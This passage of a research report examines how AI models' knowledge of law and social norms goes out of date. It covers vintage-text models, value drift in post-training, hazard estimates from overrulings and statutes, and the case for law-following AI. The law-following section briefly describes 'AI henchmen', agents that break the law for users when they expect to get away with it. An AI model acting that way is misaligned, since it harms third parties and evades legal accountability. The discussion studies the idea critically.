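Extending a trend is risky too. If support for same-sex marriage had kept growing at its earlier rate after 2022, it would have reached about 76% by 2025. Instead it fell from 71% to 68%. That fall could be sampling error, but support among Republicans fell from 55% to 41%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A model that learned in 2022 that most Americans, including most Republicans, accept same-sex marriage would still have been right about the country in 2025 but wrong about Republicans.

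### Why there is no overruling to detect

The US Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in a dated opinion that named the case. Nobody has the authority to overrule a moral norm this way. People who give up an old view seldom publish a retraction, while those who still hold it keep writing. Opinion can also shift without anybody changing their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views grow up.

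Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, describe norms as "dynamic equilibria" that people keep renegotiating as they interact. Their example is remote work, which many employers once considered unprofessional and many industries now accept. A model trained mostly on text from before the COVID-19 pandemic might advise an employee that asking to work from home will look like a lack of commitment, an assumption that no document ever repealed. Stańczak and colleagues add that researchers have worked a good deal on updating models' facts but much less on updating their values.

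Polls can take years to detect a gradual change in opinion. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of about 4.4 points. An opinion that moves by 1.7 points a year takes roughly two and a half years to move that far. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was retired 22 months after the end of its most reliable knowledge, and in that time such an opinion would move by about three points. A developer comparing two such polls could easily retire a model before they showed any change.

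### Models trained only on old text

The clearest evidence that the date of the training text matters comes from models whose makers tried to exclude all modern text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, trained on English-language books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. Some later text got into the training data by mistake, so the model has a little information about the Second World War and the United Nations.

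*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared Talkie's moral judgments with those of GPT-5.5, a recent OpenAI model. The researchers rewrote twelve old survey questions, on subjects such as contraception, spanking and married women's paid work, as unfinished sentences for each model to complete with a verdict and a reason. They drew 25 completions per question and gave priority to the most frequent verdict. Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposite verdicts on ten of the twelve questions. On interracial marriage, for example, Talkie's verdict was "unsuccessful", and its reason was that racial differences were "hostile to harmony in marriage".

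The typical gap is probably smaller than ten out of twelve suggests. The researchers wanted contested questions and drew some from a list of survey items on which opinion had moved most. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of its first 300 answers, so they had to restrict it to two verdicts. The two models differ in size and post-training as well as in the age of their training text. A better comparison is possible because talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* includes a modern model with the same architecture, trained with the same amount of computation on recent web text.

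Old text also does not reproduce what most people of the time believed. Yakura and colleagues compared Talkie's verdicts with the oldest available Gallup polls, from 1936 to 1969, and found that the verdicts matched the majority on five of eight questions. Coin flips would match at least five 36% of the time. Some of the mismatches may reflect real changes in opinion between 1930 and the date of the poll. But writers were never a representative sample of the population. According to Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the personas that Talkie produces are mostly well-off and literate, such as physicians and journalists. *Chronologic* (2026) warns that people who ask a model what "Victorians thought" about a social problem may be misled for similar reasons.

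An old attitude can show up in response to one prompt and not another. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained models on Polish text from before 1918 and gave two of them a phrase from the period, "The Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a population study, with invented numbers. Given a neutral opening for a news item from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. These are single samples, but they suggest that a test that never raises a subject can miss a prejudice about it. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) also reports that its classical Chinese model reproduces the views on gender, ethnicity and social rank found in its sources.

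In *ProgressGym* (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues further trained copies of Llama 3, a modern model, each on text from a single century, from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Researchers can use these models to test methods for keeping a model aligned with changing values. The tests can require a method to follow the moral judgments of successive centuries, predict the next shift, or handle the model's own influence on the people it learns from. Llama 3 had already been trained on modern web text, so a "fifteenth-century" model may keep some twenty-first-century values, and the models may differ less than the centuries did.

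A model's knowledge is easier to date than its values. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test with 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. Models trained on historical text gave lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoff, while a modern Llama model's probabilities changed little across the whole period. An equivalent test for values would need a list of moral changes with dates, but polls show moral views changing gradually.

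### How post-training can replace a stance

Talkie's makers tried to keep modern influence out of its post-training as well, taking example answers from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. But they also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's replies, and Levine and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback makes its behaviour anachronistic. After this training, a smaller version answered in the style of an internet list. The makers of the 1913 model avoided this problem by taking every example answer from documents written before the cutoff.

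Ordinary assistants go through far more modern post-training, which might override much of what they absorbed from older text. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) traced when this happens by putting 550 questions on eleven topics, including "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", to small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at intervals during post-training. The models answered each question five times, and GPT-4o rated how far each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

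The largest changes usually came in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Bhatia and colleagues compared WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and an AI model, with Alpaca, a set of examples written by an AI model. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first 9% of the training steps. Alpaca raised that probability by one point and the probability of a supportive answer by 15.

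The next stage was preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues say that it caused "minimal to no" drift with standard datasets, though in their own figures one algorithm, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca had raised support on immigration. They attribute the generally weaker effect to the data, because the two answers in a standard pair usually take the same stance and differ in style. With 9,453 artificial pairs that took opposite stances, another algorithm, DPO, shifted support on immigration by 53 points. A third, PPO, hardly moved it, because it penalises a model for departing from what it learned in the previous stage.

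These results suggest that on contested topics the date of the example answers can matter more than the date of the pretraining text. The examples may also come from an older model, and a developer who uses them could pass on that model's habits to a new one whose pretraining text is up to date. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat is so neutral because GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, wrote its answers.

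The date of the pretraining text may still matter a great deal, and Bhatia and colleagues explicitly leave its effect for later work. Their questions ask directly for opinions on well-known controversies, where developers have reason to supply example answers. Few example answers will address whether a manager should worry about an employee who works from home, so the pretraining text probably has more influence on unstated assumptions about matters like this.

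### Judging like ordinary people, but of which year?

Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have done or understood, which makes a social norm part of a legal test. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) investigated whether models can estimate such judgments. He repeated three studies of human participants using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions by models such as GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5. He treated each model session as a separate participant because sessions have no memory of earlier ones. Two of the studies compared different versions of a story, which he assigned at random. In about half the runs, the model also played an invented person, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education.

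The first study concerned negligence. Human participants judged somebody who had skipped a safety precaution more harshly if 90% of people took it than if 10% did, by 5.0 points on a 21-point scale. Whether the precaution was cheap or expensive, a factor legal textbooks emphasise, made a difference of only 1.1 points, which could have been chance. When models played invented people, the two differences were 9.7 and 4.4 points. Like the human participants, the models gave more weight to common practice than to cost, but they exaggerated both effects.

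In the second study, a customer buys something only to collect reward points, and the clerk lies either about the points or about what the product is. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they saw more consent in that case. Seven of the eight models showed the same pattern on each measure. In the third study, a seller promises there is no fee, but one appears only in the small print. Like the human participants, all eight models rated it more likely that a court would enforce the fee than that the customer had really agreed to it, and rated its fairness lowest. Five of the eight were closer overall to ordinary people than to people with legal training, but with so few models this could easily be chance.

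Arbel warns of a "democratic lag", in which a model may report what a past majority thought because its training froze the norms of one period. He asks whether a judgment about negligence in 2025 should rely on a model trained before the #MeToo movement. He recommends labelling models with their training cutoff date, avoiding them where attitudes are changing quickly, and retraining them when necessary.

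The experiments do not measure this lag. The human studies appeared in 2020 and 2021, before the models did, and people may have reasoned in these ways for generations. A test would need a judgment that ordinary people had reversed, and survey results from before and after the change.

The negligence study hints at how a lag would arise. The story included the number of people who took the precaution, and the models adjusted their judgments to it. To that extent they applied a referring norm, "do what careful people usually do", and the question supplied the current practice. Users seldom provide such a figure, and without one the model has to rely on its impression of what is usual, which comes from its training text.

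Institutions also lag. When the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "made in the USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a survey about 25 years old to judge how consumers understood the phrase. A model with a two-year-old training cutoff might well have been more current than that survey, though probably less accurate than a new one.

### Looking for the lag in opinion polls

Earlier research found that Americans aged 65 and over were among the groups whose opinions models reflected least well, according to *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026). One might expect the opposite if models simply held on to older attitudes. Another study found that Generation Z was among the groups models most often misrepresented, so the error does not consistently rise or fall with age. Who wrote the training text and who chose the example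 answers may matter as much as when they did so.

Researchers have begun to include dates in their tests. *ChronoCulture* (2026) has models estimate how people in a given country and period answered a survey question, such as whether most people in France agreed that "we worry too much about the future of the environment". This can show whether a model's estimates reflect changes in opinion. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) uses 250 questions from polls that nine pollsters conducted in nine countries between 1 October and 6 November 2026. All sixteen models in the study had finished training by then, so none could have memorised the results.

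To tell whether a model's answer is out of date, a tester has to compare it with both a current poll and one from around the model's cutoff, just as a tester has to check answers about law against the law at the cutoff. Simulated respondents also seem to express too little uncertainty. In one comparison, on questions that offered the option, 16% of human answers and 4% of simulated ones were "not sure". A model's answers may therefore understate how uncertain people are while a norm is changing.

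Like the legal benchmarks, these tests would fail to detect a model that estimates support for remote work perfectly but still writes a job advertisement that assumes everyone comes to the office.

### Whether models can hold a society in place

So far the models have lagged behind a society that changes independently of them, but lock-in would slow change in the society itself. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They hypothesized that existing beliefs grow stronger with each round of training on text from a model's own users. They examined this loop in simulations in which language models stood in for people, and in records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. After the release of new versions, the diversity of the conversations dropped suddenly and stayed lower.

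That drop fits the hypothesis, but it is fairly weak evidence that models keep a society's values from changing. A new version can attract different users or encourage different tasks, which would also change what people talk about. A population's views could also become less diverse and still change, if people changed their views together. The simulations can follow the whole loop, but they use artificial people.

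Yakura and colleagues found some experimental evidence that a conversation with a model can affect people's moral beliefs. They randomly assigned 240 people to chat with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and try to predict the model's moral judgments. Sessions typically took 22 minutes. Before and after, participants rated how much people a hundred years ago had valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7 in the Talkie group, and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group.

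Participants who talked to Talkie did not become more old-fashioned, as far as these measures can show. They thought less of the past, and their ratings of people today hardly changed. They also knew they were talking to a model of 1930. People who use an ordinary assistant get no such warning when it expresses a value that is ten years old, and may find that value much harder to resist.

### Whether legal change can stand in for moral change

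The pace of legal change would measure moral change best if the law always stayed about the same distance from opinion. It is a tempting measure because court rulings, unlike opinions, have dates.

The US Supreme Court's rulings on same-sex and interracial marriage came years apart from the changes in majority opinion. Gallup first found majority support for same-sex marriage in 2011, four years before *Obergefell v. Hodges* required every state to allow it in June 2015. Support stood at 60% the month before the ruling. *Loving v. Virginia* struck down the remaining bans on interracial marriage in June 1967, thirty years before Gallup first recorded majority approval of marriages between Black and white people in 1997. A year after the ruling, only 20% of Americans approved.

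Law and opinion can also move in opposite directions. In *Furman v. Georgia*, in June 1972, the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it. Public support for it rose from 50% in March of that year to 57% in November, and many states passed new death penalty laws. In 1976 the Court allowed executions under some of them.

Some legal standards change with social norms without producing a new rule that could be counted. If people begin to expect a precaution that few took ten years ago, a jury may find someone negligent for omitting it, although the law still requires only "reasonable care". Many social norms, such as whether managers think less of people who work from home, change without ever coming before a court or a legislature.

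## Estimating how much of what a model learned has changed

Nobody appears to have directly measured how much of what a language model learned about law and social norms has since changed. Published counts of overrulings, citations and amended statutes allow a rough illustration, although researchers collected them for other purposes. One count implies that 0.02% of a model's legal norms change within two years, while another implies 8%.

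### The stale share

The illustration uses two numbers for each field of norms, such as tax law or contract law. The hazard, h, is the probability per year that a norm still in force changes. The weight, w, is the field's share of the model's use, so if one question in ten concerns tax, tax law has a weight of 0.1. The weights add up to 1.

If a field's hazard stays constant, the probability that one of its norms is still the same after t years is e^(−h·t). The expected stale share is the share of the model's use that depends on norms that have changed:

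stale share after t years = sum over all fields of w × (1 − e^(−h·t))

With a single field and a hazard of 10% a year, the stale share after two years is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18.1%. When h × t is small, the stale share is close to h × t, so a hazard that is ten times too high makes the stale share almost ten times too high.

The period starts at the model's effective cutoff. Anthropic's retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 22 months after the model's most reliable knowledge ended, so two years is a realistic length. The formula also assumes that the model learned every norm correctly and that nobody supplies newer text.

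### A hazard from overrulings

According to Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?*, 236 of the Court's 29,202 rulings through its 2024 term overturned an earlier one. Some overturned several, bringing the total number of overruled decisions to 292.

Calculating a yearly hazard requires counting the years each decision was at risk. A decision from 1925 that still stands has been at risk for about a century, and one from 2015 for about ten years. The total for all 29,202 decisions is roughly 3.0 million years. Dividing 292 by 3.0 million gives a hazard of about 0.01% a year, and a stale share of 0.02% after two years.

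This estimate treats every precedent as equally important. Overruled cases had about four times the average authority of other cases, and people probably ask models more often about important precedents than about obscure ones. Multiplying the hazard by four gives 0.04% a year. After two years, about one norm in 1,250 would have changed.

The count depends on what qualifies as an overruling. Pew Research Center used the list that the Library of Congress publishes in the Constitution Annotated, a reference work on the US Constitution. This list includes a decision only if a majority of the justices explicitly said they were overturning it or used "functionally equivalent" language. The 2014 edition's list, *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision*, was broader. It marked express overrulings with an asterisk and also included others deduced from related cases.

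Experts disagree about particular cases too. Epstein, Landes and Liptak (2015), in *The Decision to Depart (or Not) from Constitutional Precedent*, compared three authorities. Two listed *McDonald v. Chicago* (2010) as overruling three nineteenth-century decisions, while Shepard's listed it as only explaining them.

The hazard also falls as a precedent ages. Of the 292 overruled decisions, 167 had stood for less than 25 years. The hazard is about 0.024% a year during a precedent's first 25 years and 0.005% a year afterwards. It would therefore be higher than the 0.01% average for a model whose users mostly ask about recent decisions.

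### A hazard from citations

The other extreme comes from the decline in courts of appeals' citations to decisions as they age, which Landes and Posner put at 4.2% a year. If every lost citation meant that a rule had changed, the stale share after two years would be 1 − e^(−0.084), or 8.1%. That is a hundred times the authority-weighted estimate from overrulings.

This figure is probably too high for case law, because many precedents are cited less over time even though their rules remain valid. The figure from overrulings is too low because it leaves out amended statutes, precedents that courts have narrowed, and texts that courts have reinterpreted.

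Epstein and his co-authors give some idea of how much we miss by counting only overruled precedents. In 628 cases that the Supreme Court decided in its 2005 to 2013 terms, they found 558 instances in which a brief asked the Court to abandon a precedent or defended one against such a request. The Court overruled the precedent in only 22 of these instances, but in 154 it departed from the precedent by overruling, criticising, questioning, limiting or distinguishing it.

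They also estimated that only about 4,000 of the Court's nearly 28,000 precedents were still "live", meaning that judges might cite them. With 154 departures in nine terms, the hazard for a live precedent would be about 0.43% a year, more than forty times the hazard from overrulings. This estimate is very rough because some precedents came under attack more than once, a court that distinguishes a precedent may leave its rule intact, and the number of live precedents is itself a guess from citation rates.

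As with the *Lemon* test, a gradual change can be hard to date. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court allowed racial segregation as "separate but equal". Blaustein and Field (1958), in *"Overruling" Opinions in the Supreme Court*, thought that almost every decision on racial discrimination since 1927 had eroded *Plessy*. When the Court ruled against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), it avoided saying that it was overruling *Plessy*. Blaustein and Field dated the overruling to *Gayle v. Browder* (1956), a two-sentence ruling on segregated transport that didn't mention *Plessy*.

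The hazard for a particular model could fall outside the range between these two. It could be lower because the list includes decisions that the Court overruled only in part, and users may ask mostly about the parts that survived. It could be higher because some statutes change much faster than 4.2% a year.

### How fast statutes change

Legislatures amend statutes far more often than the Supreme Court overrules itself. *Measuring Law Over Time*, by Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues (2021), tracked all federal statutes and regulations in the United States and Germany from 1998 to 2019. US statutes grew from 15.2 to 21.4 million words (about 1.6% a year), and US regulations from 43.9 to 84.3 million (3.1% a year).

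These rates measure how fast the law grows, which is different from the hazard that an existing rule will change. Congress can add a chapter on a new subject without affecting any older rule, or change a tax rate without making the statute any longer. German federal law even shrank in 2006, when parliament passed eight acts to tidy it up.

Data on Thai statutes come closer to a measured hazard. In the earlier benchmark by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, 2.3% of the citations went out of date within two years, which implies a hazard of about 1.2% a year.

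Some amendments change a law's wording but not its rule. Akarajaradwong and colleagues sorted 759 court cases whose cited sections the legislature had later amended. The amendment changed the rule the case depended on in 428 cases (56%) and only the wording in the other 331. For example, one amendment to the rule on dividing property after a divorce replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" but kept the equal shares. If the same proportion held for the benchmark, the hazard for rules would be about 0.65% a year. However, the two samples differ, and the 759 cases include amendments from many decades.

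Vietnamese data suggest a much higher rate for whole laws. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (Bui and Tran Minh, 2026) linked 78,361 published answers to legal questions with the laws they cited. By November 2026, 27% of the answers from 2025 and 57% of those from 2023 cited at least one law that was no longer in force. One answer from 1 January 2025 explained how much leave a husband gets when his wife has a caesarean. It correctly quoted the social insurance law of the time, which a new law replaced six months later.

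The share of answers that cite only current laws therefore falls from 73% for 2025 to 43% for 2023, a decline of about 26% a year. This greatly overstates how often rules change, because an answer counts as outdated if any law it cites has been replaced, and a new law often repeats much of the old one. Of 186 articles in Vietnam's 2012 Labour Code, 113 had a successor with similar wording in the 2019 code, though 92 of those had a new number. A model that learned the old code might state a rule correctly but cite the wrong article number.

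| Basis of the hazard | Hazard per year | Changed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Overrulings by the US Supreme Court | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| The same, weighted by authority | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| Departures from live Supreme Court precedents | 0.43% | 0.9% |
| Thai statute sections, changes of the rule | 0.65% | 1.3% |
| Thai statute sections, any change of text | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Citations by US courts of appeals | 4.2% | 8.1% |
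| Vietnamese answers citing a replaced law | 26% | 41% |

For ordinary statutes, a hazard of around 1% a year seems the most reasonable of these figures, because it comes from checking the same provisions twice. But it rests on one Thai benchmark, which mostly covers the country's Civil and Commercial Code. Social norms have no comparable figure. Polls show some opinions moving by one or two percentage points a year, but that is the share of people who changed their view, and estimating a hazard requires a date on which the norm itself changed.

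### An example with three fields

Even a single court overturns precedents more often in some fields of law than in others. Criminal procedure accounts for 11% of all Supreme Court rulings but 27% of those that overturned a precedent, according to Pew Research Center. Federal taxation accounts for 5.1% of all rulings and 2.5% of the overturning ones. Relative to the number of rulings, the Court overturned precedents about five times as often in criminal procedure as in tax. A model's knowledge of tax law may still go out of date sooner, because legislatures often revise rates and thresholds.

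Suppose half of the legal questions people ask a model concern case law, with a hazard of 0.4% a year, close to the rate of departures from live precedents. Another 40% concern ordinary statutes, with the Thai hazard of 1.2%. The remaining 10% concern tax and benefit rules that the government revises often, with a hazard of 25%. The weights are invented, and the last hazard is a guess close to the Vietnamese figure.

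| Field | Weight | Hazard per year | Changed within the field after 2 years | Contribution to the stale share after 2 years | Contribution after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case law | 50% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.40% | 0.99% |
| Ordinary statutes | 40% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 0.95% | 2.33% |
| Tax and benefit rules | 10% | 25% | 39.3% | 3.93% | 7.13% |
| Total | 100% | | | 5.28% | 10.45% |

After two years, about 5% of the questions people ask the model depend on rules that have changed. Tax and benefits account for three quarters of these, although they make up only a tenth of all questions. The share affected by changed rules grows more slowly after that, because many tax and benefit rules have already changed once.

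For the same reason, averaging the hazards first gives estimates that are too high. The average hazard, weighted by use, is 3.18% a year. Using it in the formula gives 6.2% after two years and 14.7% after five, compared with 5.3% and 10.5% when the fields are kept separate.

A model's stale share can vary greatly between customers. If an accounting firm's questions are 10% case law, 20% ordinary statutes and 70% tax and benefits, the stale share after two years is 28%. If a contract lawyer's questions are 80% case law, 19% ordinary statutes and 1% tax and benefits, it is about 1.5%. A developer that published only the average of 5% would mislead both customers.

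A changed rule doesn't always change the answer to a user's question, so the stale share overstates the number of wrong outcomes. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested models with two versions of the law. Reading today's text of amended sections lowered the models' agreement with the court's verdict only from 59.2% to 57.6%, and for repealed sections, agreement fell from 58.4% to 53.9%. Both drops are small partly because these models were often wrong with either text.

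### When many norms change together

The formula gives an expected share, which would be a good forecast if thousands of norms changed independently, but a single ruling or statute can change many at once.

Pew Research Center counts *Loper Bright*, which ended deference to agencies under *Chevron*, as one of the 21 rulings that overturned a precedent in the 2005 to 2024 terms. The hazard from overrulings therefore gives *Chevron* the same weight as a precedent that courts applied twice. But federal courts had used *Chevron* in disputes about pollution, immigration, medicine and many other subjects, so its end affected all of them at once.

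Suppose a method of interpretation affects 5% of a model's legal answers, and courts have a 1% chance per year of abandoning it. Over two years, its expected contribution to the stale share is about 0.1%, but the actual contribution will be either zero, if the method survives (a 98% chance), or 5%, fifty times the expected value, if courts abandon it. If the same 5% depended on 500 separate rules, each with the same chance of being abandoned, about ten would change over two years, and the contribution would almost always be close to 0.1%. A developer that plans only for the expected value would therefore be badly unprepared for a change like *Loper Bright*.

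New statutes produce similar jumps, and a field of law can look very stable before one passes. In 69 of the 74 narcotics cases in the Thai benchmark, the court applied law that the legislature later repealed. About 60% of the rulings by Thailand's Constitutional Court cite law that is no longer in force, largely because the country replaced its constitution in 2007 and again in 2017.

The Vietnamese answers also fit an uneven pace of change. If laws had lapsed at a constant 26% a year, about 93% of the answers from 2016 would now cite at least one replaced law. The actual share is 59%, almost the same as for 2023. Several major laws may have changed recently after a quiet period, or some of the laws people asked about in 2016 may last much longer than others.

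The more norms an answer depends on, the more likely it is that at least one has changed. If an answer requires five statute sections, each with an independent annual hazard of 1.2%, the probability that at least one changes within two years is 11%, compared with 2.4% for a single section. The effect is smaller when changes cluster on the same questions, as they often do. The Thai benchmark's cases cite between five and six sections on average, and 65% of all citations are still current. If changes were spread evenly and independently, only about 9% of the cases would have all their citations still current, but 29% do. Some of this difference arises because the cases vary in age and in how many sections they cite.

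### How the judges affect the hazard

The hazard from overrulings is an average over more than two centuries, and the rate has varied a great deal in that time. The Supreme Court issued 10 rulings overturning a precedent in the 1905 to 1924 terms, 69 in the 1965 to 1984 terms, and 21 in the 2005 to 2024 terms. Relative to the number of existing precedents, the rate was almost four times as high in 1965 to 1984 as in 2005 to 2024, so an estimate from either period would have been badly wrong for the other.

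Shorter periods vary even more. Blaustein and Field counted 21 overruling decisions in Harlan Stone's five years as chief justice (1941–1946), but only three in John Marshall's 34 years (1801–1835). Marshall's Court had few precedents to overrule, which explains part of the difference. There were only five in the nine years under William Howard Taft (1921–1930).

New appointments can change the hazard suddenly. In *Hepburn v. Griswold* (1870), the Court ruled by five votes to three against a law that made people accept paper money for existing debts. Two supporters of the law then filled vacancies on the Court, and in 1871 the Court overruled *Hepburn* by five votes to four. Blaustein and Field were certain that the Court would not have overruled it at that time without the vacancies.

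An estimate for the next two years should therefore give more weight to the current judges than to the long-run average. It could also use warning signs such as criticism from lower courts and lawyers, which Epstein and his co-authors found predicted departures from precedent better than whether the precedent concerned the Constitution. But lawyers choose which precedents to attack, and they seem to attack constitutional ones about twice as often as others. The Court could therefore be more likely to depart from a constitutional precedent than from another, even if it treats all attacked precedents alike.

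### Data that could replace the illustration

Developers could replace the invented weights with ones based on records of what people ask their models, sorted by field and jurisdiction. A model with many users in Vietnam would need different hazard rates from one used mainly in Germany.

For statutes, the hazards could be estimated from collections that keep every version of a provision. The Thai collection contains 394,943 dated texts of 106,041 sections. *A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code* (Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset of federal statutes from 1926 to 2023. Researchers could compare each section from one year to the next to estimate how often Congress changes the text in each field. They would still need to separate changes to the rule from changes that affect only the wording. Dating the changes would also be difficult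 because the official US Code can lag several years behind the law, as Coupette and colleagues point out.

Case law would require more manual work. Researchers would have to record narrowed and abandoned precedents as well as overruled ones, as Epstein et al. did. They would also have to extend the count to lower courts and to precedents that no brief had attacked.

It might be simpler to measure the stale share directly. Researchers could take a random sample of real questions and have lawyers answer them under the law at a model's training cutoff, then again under the law two years later. The share of questions whose correct answer had changed would estimate the stale share without using hazards. For questions about manners or fairness, panels of ordinary people could replace the lawyers. If the true share were 5%, a sample of about 1,800 questions would measure it to within one percentage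 point. Researchers would have to repeat the exercise over several periods, because most two-year periods would not include a change as large as *Loper Bright*.

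## Whether a model should follow every change

Counting the norms that have changed does not show which changes a model should adopt, because a new law can create an injustice as well as end one, and an official may issue an order without having the power to do so. The main arguments about what a model should do appeal to lawmakers' authority, the improvement of norms over time, people's need for stable rules, and theories of how to read a legal text.

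### The argument from authority

*Law-Following AI* proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when the people they work for order them. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally and break the law whenever that helps the user and they expect to get away with it. Applied to changes in the law, its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

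1. In a democracy, law comes from institutions that citizens can vote out, lobby or challenge in court.
2. This gives law more legitimacy than any other single source of values, including the opinions of an AI company's staff.
3. The legitimacy comes from how a law was made, so a law passed yesterday has as much of it as an old one.
4. A model should therefore follow the law now in force, whether or not its developer likes the change.

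O'Keefe and colleagues support the second premise with the example of Google's image generator Gemini, which in early 2024 portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse after Google had tried to make its pictures of people more varied. Many critics objected that a company was imposing its own values. Law also has practical advantages over ethics, because people mostly agree on which texts count as law, and courts can settle disputes about what those texts mean.

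The third premise is the weakest. A proper procedure can produce an unjust law, and a government can make law without a proper procedure. Kolt and colleagues mention laws that supported genocide, slavery and racial discrimination, and conclude that a well-aligned AI system clearly would not comply with them. But they also see serious risks in letting AI systems choose which laws to obey, since this could make the law less certain and less equally applied. They suggest international human rights as a possible outside standard. That would help with the worst laws, but probably not with a tax that harms a minority too weak to change it through elections.

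Neither paper claims that a model must obey every law. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the core of criminal, constitutional and accident law far more important than a rule against jaywalking, and think the case for law-following is strongest for agents that exercise government power. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises a meeting where more than forty scholars discussed the proposal, but doesn't try to state a consensus.

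Kolt and colleagues treat law as a "lower bound", a minimum that a system must meet and may need to exceed. If this is right, new prohibitions and new permissions should affect a model differently. A model has to stop arranging a type of high-interest loan when a legislature bans it. If the legislature later lifts the ban, the model has to stop calling the loan illegal, but it can still warn users against it.

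A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, the 2022 online essay that introduced the proposal, objected that it adds little, because an AI system that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously good. This may be true of the law against murder. But recent changes in the law are often controversial, and people's preferences then conflict, while the law sets a single rule.

That answer can still be hard to find. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent relying on its own reading of the law might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide, leaving aside improper influences such as bribery. But prediction can put a model ahead of the law. In spring 2026, a model that correctly predicted the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter* would have treated *Humphrey's Executor* as no longer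 binding, although lower courts still had to follow it. A developer who chose this approach would have to specify which court's decisions the model should predict.

### The argument from improvement

Another reason to follow changes is that people usually change a norm because they have found something wrong with it. Later norms should therefore be better on average, so a model would do best to follow the newest. The judge Benjamin Cardozo made a similar claim about courts in 1921, writing that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another". Posner later proposed that judge-made law tends towards economically efficient rules.

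Gennaioli and Shleifer (2005), in *The Evolution of Precedent*, examined these claims with a mathematical model of lawsuits about dog bites. An owner can prevent bites with a leash. Two facts matter in each case: the dog's aggressiveness, a, and the victim's quietness, q, where a low q means the victim provoked the dog. Both range from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. A leash is worth its cost if a + q is at least 1, so an ideal law would hold the owner liable in exactly those cases.

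Judges in the dog-bite model use simpler rules. The first judge sets a threshold, A, and holds owners liable if their dog's aggressiveness is at least A. This produces two kinds of error:

- share of cases in which an owner wrongly escapes liability = A²/2
- share of cases in which an owner is wrongly liable = (1 − A)²/2

With a threshold of 0.5, dog owners wrongly escape liability in 12.5% of cases and wrongly pay in another 12.5%, so the rule gives the wrong result in 25%. A judge who favours owners might choose 0.8. Owners would then wrongly escape liability in 32% of cases and wrongly pay in 2%.

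Later judges can overrule the precedent and replace its threshold with the one they prefer, though doing so takes effort and exposes them to criticism. Some judges are unbiased, and the rest are split equally between those who favour owners and those who favour victims. Gennaioli and Shleifer found that such changes do not improve the law on average, because a biased judge is as willing to replace an unbiased rule as an unbiased judge is to replace a biased one. When judges disagree strongly, the rule keeps switching. The Supreme Court's reversal on paper money in 1871, after two new justices had joined it, closely resembles this.

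As an exception, the law settles on the efficient threshold if unbiased judges find it easier to change the law than biased judges do and the disagreement between judges is moderate.

Results are better if judges distinguish cases, which in the dog-bite model means keeping the old threshold and also considering the victim's behaviour. Suppose both types of error do equal harm, and an unbiased judge refines the threshold of 0.5. Owners of calmer dogs are then liable only if the victim's quietness is at least 0.75, and owners of more aggressive dogs if it is at least 0.25. The share of wrong results falls from 25% to 12.5%.

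Such changes improve the law on average, even when judges are biased, as long as the personal burden of making them is low enough. Particular changes can still make the law worse, especially when one strongly biased judge follows another. The law reaches the best possible rule only if every judge is unbiased, the two errors are equally harmful, and changing the law places little burden on judges.

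A ruling that takes account of a new fact is therefore better evidence of improvement than one that replaces a rule with its opposite. This result is only theoretical, and it concerns efficiency and judges, so it may not apply to justice or to legislatures.

The history of the death penalty in the United States is a harder test for the argument. The Supreme Court struck down the existing laws in 1972 but allowed new ones four years later, and public support rose steeply until 1994 before falling most of the way back. Unless circumstances changed enough to justify both the rise and the fall, at least one was a mistake. A developer who updated a model in 1994 in the belief that newer opinion is better would have given it a view that many Americans later abandoned.

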